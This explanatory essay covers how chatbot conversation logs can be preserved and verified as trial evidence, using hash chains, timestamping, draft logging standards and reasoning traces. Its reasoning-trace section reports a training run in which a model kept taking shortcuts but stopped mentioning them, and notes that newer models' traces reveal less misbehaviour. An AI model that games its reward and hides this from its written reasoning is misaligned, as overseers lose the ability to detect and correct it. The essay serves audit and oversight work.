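In Nora's log, her first prompt is entry 1, the assistant's first reply is entry 2, and the permission is entry 4. If someone later deletes the words "as the owner", entry 4 no longer produces the stored h_4. If they also replace h_4, h_5 no longer matches. Removing an entry, adding one in the middle or swapping two also breaks the chain. An expert can find the break in seconds by recalculating the chain.

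But the provider can recalculate the chain too. It could alter entry 4 and compute new hash values for that entry and all later ones, and the chain would still look valid. It could also remove the last few entries without breaking the chain. To prevent this, the provider has to deposit the latest hash value with someone it doesn't control, such as a court or a time-stamping service. An altered log would then not produce the deposited value. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of timestamp in 1991, and their company, Surety, later printed hash values in the classified pages of The New York Times.

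Lodging a value protects only the entries made before it. If the provider lodges one every midnight, it can rewrite Friday afternoon's conversation undetected until midnight that night. The chain also can't show that an entry was accurate when the provider wrote it. If the software had recorded the wrong reply as entry 2, the chain would preserve that mistake. A reply that the system never logged leaves no gap, because each entry refers only to the one logged before it.

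Hash values could also ease the conflict with privacy. A provider could build the chain from the hash of each message, delete the text on its normal schedule and keep only the hashes, which are 32 bytes each with a common method. If Nora had saved her own copy of the reply, an expert could compute its hash and compare it with the provider's. A match would make her copy much more credible, even though the provider had deleted the text.

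The user's copy would have to match the original exactly, down to the last space, for the hash to confirm it. Short replies need extra protection, because anyone holding the hash of a one-word answer could try "Yes" and "No" until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a random number to each message before hashing it and storing that number with the user's copy. None of this helps a user who kept no copy, because the text can't be recovered from its hash.

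### Draft standards for AI logs

Several people have proposed standards built on such techniques. The closest to this subject is *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one has no official standing. It builds on SCITT, a published design in which a company signs a statement, registers it in a log that can only be added to, and receives a receipt.

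Kamimura wrote the draft after Grok produced large numbers of harmful images in January 2026 while the company maintained that its moderation was working, a claim outsiders could not check. Under the draft, a system would log every request before any safety check, then log one outcome for it, either a refusal, a generated reply or an error. An auditor could compare the totals. If a company had logged 1,000 requests but only 300 refusals, 690 generated replies and five errors, it would have to explain the five requests with no outcome.

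Kamimura acknowledges that a system could bypass logging and leave no trace. A company could also remove a request together with its outcome and the totals would still balance, although the outside log should reveal the removal.

The draft has a bigger problem for Nora's trial: it records too little about the replies. It would label both replies she received "generated", although one told her to get permission and the other told her to go ahead. It also forbids storing the prompt, keeps only its hash, and makes even the hash of the reply optional. This suits a regulator who wants to check a company's refusal rate without reading people's chats, but a jury would need to get the text from somewhere else.

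In *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts*, Dawkins (2026) proposes receipts for a European rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI. The receipt for a chatbot session would show that the company had told the user this or had considered it obvious. A separate receipt, for generated content, would hold a hash of the text and the model's version, which could help confirm a saved reply. Both exclude names and email addresses, so prosecutors would need other evidence to connect either receipt to Nora.

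Another draft on the IETF website covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It calls for records held by someone other than the operator, because operators can alter their own logs. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company that a victim's family is suing.

International standards bodies are further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in spring 2026 and that a related European standard went out for comment. Neither was final in June. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the international standard covers logging "events in AI systems" for use with a risk management system. A company can log an event, such as a refusal or a fault, without keeping any of the conversation, so even a company that followed the standard might not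 have the replies a court needed.

*TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026) proposes a way to date text that someone has copied out of the app. If Nora had pasted the assistant's reply into a document, the document's date would show when she saved it, not when the model wrote it. The method would hide the time of writing in the model's choice of words, using secret keys that change over time and that the provider can't use to backdate a text. Che and colleagues designed it for copyright disputes and report that it can recover the time without error. It would help to date a pasted reply, but it wouldn't show what Nora had asked or whether she had read the answer. A one-word reply would also be too short to carry the hidden signal.

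Their list of what evidence law requires of a timestamp is useful for chat logs generally. The time should be accurate and come from a reliable process. Changes to the text should be detectable, and outsiders should be able to check the result without trusting the provider. The system should create the timestamp routinely, not for a lawsuit. Ball's 2024 export would have failed most of these tests.

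A picture file can contain a signed record of its origin. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) explain in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that such a record is practically impossible to forge without the signing key but is lost in a screenshot. An investigator who finds a generated picture on a phone should therefore copy the file, not just photograph the screen.

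### What a reasoning trace can prove

The reasoning trace is more text from the same model, and it may leave out something that affected the reply. It is the most tempting internal record to rely on because it looks like an explanation of the reply, and a juror might treat it as the model's confession.

Google found a clear example in one of its own training runs, which involved reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent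 by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The traces would have included mentions of about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the traces would therefore have reported a fall of about 10 percent when the true number had risen by about a quarter.

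In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the run that produced the 36.4 percent figure was small and not part of any model Google released, so the figure is not a rate for Gemini 4 Argon. The shortcuts were also unrelated to conversations like Nora's.

Reasoning traces are still worth keeping. In the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that reading traces has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but they warn that changes in training could undermine this. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they think their safety team at Google DeepMind has moved researchers away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

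Newer models may give auditors less to read. *Astra is hard to monitor* includes a passage from OpenAI's safety documentation reporting that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. On December 2, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. The report is mainly about agents, but it counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight.

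A trace is therefore better evidence of what a system registered than of what it missed. If the trace behind Nora's second reply mentioned that the money might belong to tenants, an auditor could fairly conclude that the system had registered the possibility. She should not conclude that the system had missed it just because the trace didn't mention it. If the model produced no trace for a reply, she would have only the settings, the flags and reruns.

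### A record for the trial and a record for the audit

A prosecution needs a much less complete record than an audit does. The table lists what each would need and the main objection someone might raise to keeping it or handing it over.

| Item | For the user's trial | For auditing the system | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and files, in order, with times and discarded versions | Yes | Yes | Privacy |
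| Evidence of who used the account | Yes | Rarely | Privacy |
| Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| System prompt, memory and tool results | If a reply can't be understood without them | Yes | Trade secrets, and privacy for the memory |
| Sampling settings | No | Yes | Hardly any |
| Flags and reviewers' notes | Rarely | Yes | May help people evade detection |
| Reasoning trace | Rarely | Yes | Trade secrets, and the risk of reading too much into it |
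| Working copy of the model | No | If someone needs to rerun the conversation | Cost and security |

The minimum record for a trial is roughly what a careful investigator could copy from a phone, plus the model version. It should include the whole of any conversation that a prosecutor quotes, even if the jury sees only part of it. The investigator should compute a hash value when making the copy and give the hash to the defence, so that both sides can check later that they have the same text.

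Storage costs are a poor reason to refuse to keep most of the fuller record. A system prompt may be long, but a company can use the same one for millions of conversations, so it needs to store each version only once. A 32-byte hash in each conversation's record would identify the version used. For ten billion conversations, the hashes would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Memory and tool results would take up more space because they differ from user to user.

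The working model is the expensive part of the record. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up one or two terabytes. Storing that is cheap, but running the model requires costly hardware and staff who still know how to operate it. The file is also among the most valuable things the company owns. A court could let the company run the test itself while a neutral expert watched, and could require the test only when the lawyers had shown that how often the model gives a certain kind of reply would matter to the case.

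Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting who reads the record than for deleting it. A judge can read a system prompt in private or let one expert for each side see it. Nora's lawyer might need only the sentence about customers owning their businesses. The company could give the lawyer that sentence and keep the rest confidential, if someone independent had checked that nothing else in the prompt was relevant to the reply.

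Privacy is a stronger objection, especially for memory. To find out why the assistant called Nora the owner, someone might have to search months of her chats, including ones about her health or family. The search should start with the memory notes that the software gave the model for this conversation, if the company recorded them. Anyone searching would need to open an older chat only if the notes pointed to it.

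The two records may also disappear at different times. The conversation may stay in Nora's account for years, but the software company could change its system prompt the following week, and the model's maker could replace the model the following month. By the time a lawyer realised that the words "as the owner" needed explaining, the records that could explain them might be gone. A preservation request should therefore cover the settings and internal records from the start, even when the police need only the conversation. The companies can keep them unread until a judge decides that somebody has a good reason to see them.
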